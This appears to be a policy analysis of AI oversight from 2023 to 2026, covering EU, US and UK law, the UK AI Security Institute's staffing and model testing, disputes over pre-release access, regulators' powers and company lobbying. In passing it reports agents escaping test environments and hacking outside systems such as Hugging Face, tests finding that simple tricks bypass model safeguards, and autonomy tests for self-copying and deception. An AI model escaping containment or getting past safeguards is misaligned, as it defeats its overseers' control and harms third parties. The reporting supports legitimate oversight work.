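| Idea | The four companies' position in 2023 | Law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Divided | None |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | In favour | Compulsory in the EU for the most capable models, voluntary at federal level in the US |
| Compute thresholds | Broadly in favour, with disputes about the level | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California |
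| Independent audits | In favour in principle | No general duty |
| Companies' written safety policies | In favour | Compulsory for large developers in California |
| Labels | In favour | A duty in the EU's AI Act |
| Pause in training | Opposed or silent | None |
| Limits on development | Some staff proposed mild versions | None on training as such |
| Strict liability | Little visible support | EU product law covers defective software |
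| Public computing | Some contributed resources | Federal pilot and a planned Californian cluster |
| Protection from discrimination and job loss | Promised tests and research on bias | High-risk rules in the EU, older employment and civil rights laws in the US |

The EU has turned most of the testing agenda into legal duties. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on what counts as "serious". A separate EU law, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, so developers are not liable for every accident.

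California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a written safety policy. The responsible scaling policy thus went from a non-profit's proposal to law in a little over two years. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's audit requirement.

American protections against present harms have weakened the most. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its sections on civil rights and workers. That July he signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions on the language models that agencies may buy, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* argues that proposed changes would also weaken the EU's high-risk rules and give AI developers special permission to process sensitive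 data.

Trump's order of June 2026 brought back government testing but made it voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the text in the Federal Register, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes similarities between some of the new order's tasks and those in the order that Trump had revoked. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating the models, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how strict the tests are.

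Congress is still considering several of the ideas from 2023. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one bill would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A draft like this could cancel California's rule on safety policies if it became law.

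Senate negotiators have gone back to something close to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, first reported by Reuters, that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could appeal in federal court. Unlike a licensing agency, the government would have to object to a release in order to stop it. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, a duty of care that falls short of strict liability. In September the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

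## How governments built expertise of their own and what they still need from the companies

Any agency that runs the tests American senators are arguing about will need staff who know how to test a frontier model. Britain's technology department had one such person in June 2023, when Britain started hiring more, and the country now employs more than 100 technical staff to do this work. They can check much of what companies tell ministers, but they get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 they lost some of that access because the White House asked two companies to withhold it.

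### Hiring in Britain

Hogarth measured his progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The table combines the figures he and his successors published with the 10 hires he mentioned to the House of Lords.

| Date | Combined experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | About 10 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | – |
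| Early 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | – | Over 30 |
| 2025–26 | – | Over 100 |

The Frontier AI Taskforce's research team had 50 years of combined experience after 11 weeks, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits. Growth later slowed, and *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) shows a rise of only 12% between November and January. By then, David Krueger had returned to Cambridge, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had stepped back to focus on other projects.

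Total years of experience are an easy but crude measure of a government's expertise. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had worked in machine learning for eight years. Hiring him added more than twice the experience the government had started with. But the total counts a year at DeepMind the same as a year at a university, and it doesn't show whether ministers listen to the experts they hire. By May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave a headcount instead.

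Irving's arrival is better evidence of success than the total. In July 2023, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that the government might get some good people, but perhaps never someone like Irving. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government for less than private employers pay. In September 2023, Hogarth planned to enlarge the team tenfold again, which took more than two years. DSIT, the technology department, reported over 100 technical staff in its accounts for 2025–26.

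The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its job narrowed with the second change of name, when the UK government said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has kept some social research, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people. But ministers now have less reason to ask the government's best AI testers whether a hiring tool discriminates.

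In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, more than the £100 million the taskforce started with. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a figure of £500 million, but that also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

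### From an access agreement to a report

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. At the Bletchley summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and DSIT says the institute has since secured access agreements with the major developers. Such an agreement has to settle awkward practical matters, including how many days the testers get, who sees the results, and whether the testers can use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.

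The testers then choose what to measure. In early 2024 Hogarth listed four subjects:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes a chemical, biological or cyber attack meaningfully easier.
- **Societal impacts:** how people use AI systems and how using them affects people.
- **Autonomy:** whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or build stronger AI.
- **Safeguards:** how well a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get around them.

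To test whether a model makes misuse easier, the testers need to know how much further someone gets with it than with a search engine. A model that recites facts from a chemistry textbook has not necessarily helped an attacker, who could have bought the textbook. Making this comparison for weapons takes specialists from outside AI. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists.

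The institute wrote its own software, Inspect, for much of the routine work, and in 2024 made it free for anyone to use. A tester can write a set of tasks once and run them on many models. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. When a government shares its testing tools, outside researchers can look for mistakes in its methods, though they cannot repeat a test on a model they do not have.

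The institute's tests have been useful even for models already on sale. In April 2024 it tested several publicly available models and found that even basic tricks got past their safeguards. A year earlier, OpenAI had shown the European Commission its safeguards working. A team like the institute's could have told the Commission what that demonstration left out.

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of the results, found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed expert tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2023 a minister could have got figures like these only from a company, if a company had measured them.

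Companies and security officials see more of the findings than the public does. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the report, explains that the institute's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards and decide how to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit pre-release tests with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities. But techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the public report combines the results of many models. There are good reasons to combine them, since a detailed account of a working attack would help attackers, and a company that expected public embarrassment might stop sharing its models. As a result, Parliament can learn from the report that AI systems are getting better at hacking, but not which company's safeguards are the weakest.

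### Disputes over access

Companies first promised Britain early access to their models in June 2023, and people were soon arguing about whether they had provided it. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had still not let the institute test their models before release. A month later, the institute said that it had tested one frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. These accounts can both be true. The promises had no deadlines or penalties, so it was hard to say when a company had broken one.

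The dispute in September 2026 was more serious because it involved a second government. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented this as Anthropic's decision.

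Two weeks later it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters also reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, but Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and could have used the warning too.

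According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before the first report. By the time the White House relented, the three models launched in September had been out for 19 days. The institute could still test them, but it had lost the chance to find a flaw before customers or criminals did.

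If the AI Security Institute lost access to closed models, it could partly replace them with open models, which anyone can download and no company or foreign government can withhold once they are released. The institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It would therefore learn about new cyber capabilities roughly half a year late, which is a long delay when officials want to repair software before a new model can attack it.

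Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private testing firms, set the standards those firms must meet, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. More private testers would increase the supply of independent experts, who were scarce in 2023. Private firms would not solve the access problem, because they need the developer's permission just as the institute does, and only legislation could give the institute a right to test.

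### Former company staff and unreleased research

Many of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. They include Irving, its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who led OpenAI's governance team. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute.

As far as the record shows, Sunak had nobody comparable to Leung in the room when he met the three company heads in May 2023. Leung's background is a reason to want other advisers too, but the institute's arrangement is close to the one Hübert and colleagues' model supports. Former company staff build tests, and staff who never worked for a company can check them. The taskforce also applied its department's rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving. There is no public information on whether those rules have ever kept someone from testing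 a former employer's model.

The government is also accepting resources from the companies. It plans to spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for it. If they provide the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's support will come from companies whose models could create the risks it studies. The £200 million may overstate their contribution, since a company that contributes the use of its own models can value that use at its own prices. Still, the lab will find it harder to criticise either company if it relies on them for most of its resources.

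A government also learns little from testing about research that a company has not yet turned into a product. In late November 2026 the institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the risk that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He had the letter he received from the institute's two directors published (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 28 November he spoke to Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Altman.

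Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them, and what governments should do. Only the companies could tell him about their research, but he could have asked almost anyone about government policy, and this time the prime minister had his own staff whose advice he could compare with the companies' answers.

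### The American centre

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. It made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

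Current figures for CAISI's staff and budget are harder to find than those for the British institute. Congress provided $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2024, about 6% of what Britain added to its institute's funding in October 2026, though the British money may cover several years.

CAISI's place in government is also uncertain. Trump's June 2026 order gave a new group the job of vetting models, which some officials thought CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue its tests, but it was no longer clear whether it could publish the findings. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A developer may ask for a better-equipped tester out of self-interest, because officials are more likely to believe a company's good news if they can verify it.

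Testing in the United States is officially voluntary, but in the summer of 2026 the companies had little choice. The administration blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

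According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary process promised in Trump's order did not exist yet. The Next Web reports that an official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with a list of customers that the government has to approve.

The companies did not control the decisions to block or release models, which is a large change from 2023. But even with power over releases, the government still needs the developer's cooperation and good testers to find out what a model can do. Outsiders cannot see what evidence officials relied on when they made these decisions.

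In August the administration decided to limit its security review to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Yet checking before release arguably matters more for open models, because nobody can recall the copies if someone discovers a danger later, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a closed model.

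### Powers to demand information

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Britain's lower house, described the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. She asked which reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her questions point to a limit of the institute's work, since a team that has access to a finished model for a few weeks may learn a lot about the model without finding out about an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

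Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model through the programming interface or the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

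The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

On paper, this is a much stronger position than Britain's, but the Commission needs people who know which documents to request and can recognise a misleading answer. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators. It is harder to find out how many of them could run a dangerous-capability evaluation, or what the office's current budget is.

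How far the Act applies to unreleased systems is also disputed. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission may soon test that argument, as Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

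In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a much older power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. This authority lets the agency act without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But the agency usually gets records and testimony by subpoena after something has gone wrong, and it can't get results from tests that nobody ran.

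| Body | How it gets information | If a company refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary agreements | No penalty | A company or the White House can interrupt access |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | No formal penalty, though the White House can apply pressure | Doubt over whether it can publish |
| European Commission | Powers under the AI Act | Fines and limits on sales | Uncertain reach over research before release |
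| FTC (US) | Subpoenas under consumer protection law | A court can enforce the demand | Learns mainly about past events |

The British institute has the strongest public record of testing but the weakest legal position, and the reverse is true of the Commission. Ideally a government would have both, because a legal right to inspect a model is of little use without skilled inspectors. In McCarty's model, however, compulsion may make a company look less hard for problems if it expects the regulator to use the results against it. The AI developers now disclosing accidents are also the ones facing investigation. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear what happens to those that don't.

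### From adviser to advocate

The companies spent more on lobbying as governments built their own expertise. OpenAI's federal filings show that it spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times as much. The increase is real, but it probably overstates how much OpenAI's behaviour changed. The company disclosed no lobbying of Congress until the last quarter of 2023, so most of that year's total may cover only three months and leave out Altman's meetings in the spring.

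Fees for lobbying on AI across all companies came to nearly $130 million in 2025. That figure is less reliable than OpenAI's own total because American filings list the subjects a client lobbied on but don't divide the money among them. Anyone adding up the spending on AI has to decide how much of a chipmaker's bill, for example, to count.

Anthropic's behaviour also shows the change. In 2023 Clark gave tutorials and asked for better measurement, and none of the four companies supported a pause in development. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier", according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. By October the company was circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on the 16th.

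According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Firms that evaluated models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

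The court requirement would give the government's own testers a lot of work, because officials would need evidence about an unreleased model to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Most of that evidence would belong to the company they were suing. A government with good access and skilled staff might meet the standard, but one in Britain's position in June 2023 could not. There is still a case for a high standard, because an official who could block a product on suspicion might do so for political reasons.

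A finished bill saves a busy legislator's staff weeks of drafting, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe. It is also easier to judge than a private briefing. After Politico published the text, critics could point to particular clauses, and Anthropic agreed to change one.

Anthropic has also hired one of the people who built Britain's expertise. Matt Clifford helped plan the Bletchley summit, was vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

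Irving brought the government knowledge it lacked when he left Google DeepMind for the institute, whereas Clifford's move takes knowledge of government to a company. Clifford may well keep his two jobs separate by withdrawing from some decisions, but that is difficult when so much of what ARIA funds involves AI.

### A comparison with cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to protect data from quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential.

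Officials needed to know whether the attack broke the encryption that governments were adopting. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reported in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the two main American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised governments to keep moving to the new methods. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

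Readers could confirm Anthropic's proofs without trusting the company or its model, because the proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Experts still had to work out which real systems the theorems affected, but many such experts worked outside the AI companies. NIST had begun an open competition for post-quantum cryptography in 2016, and researchers around the world spent years attacking one another's designs before it published the first standards in 2024. Frontier AI had no comparable group of outside experts in 2023, and even Britain's institute is barely three years old.

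Early access probably mattered here too. The panel's assessment is dated November, and the papers came out on the last day of that month, so the panel had almost certainly seen the work in advance. NIST was also judging its own standards, which gave it an interest in finding them sound, although any cryptographer could read the same papers and object.

A mathematical proof is much easier to share than a frontier model. Once Anthropic had published its proofs, everyone had all the evidence. If OpenAI says that an unreleased model cannot help to build a biological weapon, the evidence is how the model behaves, and only OpenAI can run it. No computer can check the claim line by line. More experts would help officials only if they could test the model.

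Events in the same week showed that the advantage disappears quickly when results stay private. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the American government about weaknesses in current cryptography, and officials urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from the published lattice results, The Record reported in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

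Secrecy may be the right choice, since publishing a working attack could expose data before anyone had replaced the encryption. The National Security Agency's own cryptographers can examine the findings, so the government depends much less on the companies here than it did for AI in 2023. University cryptographers could judge the lattice papers for themselves, but they cannot judge results they have not seen. The panel could check what Anthropic's internal model had proved in the published papers but had no way to find out what it would prove next, so officials still have to ask the company.
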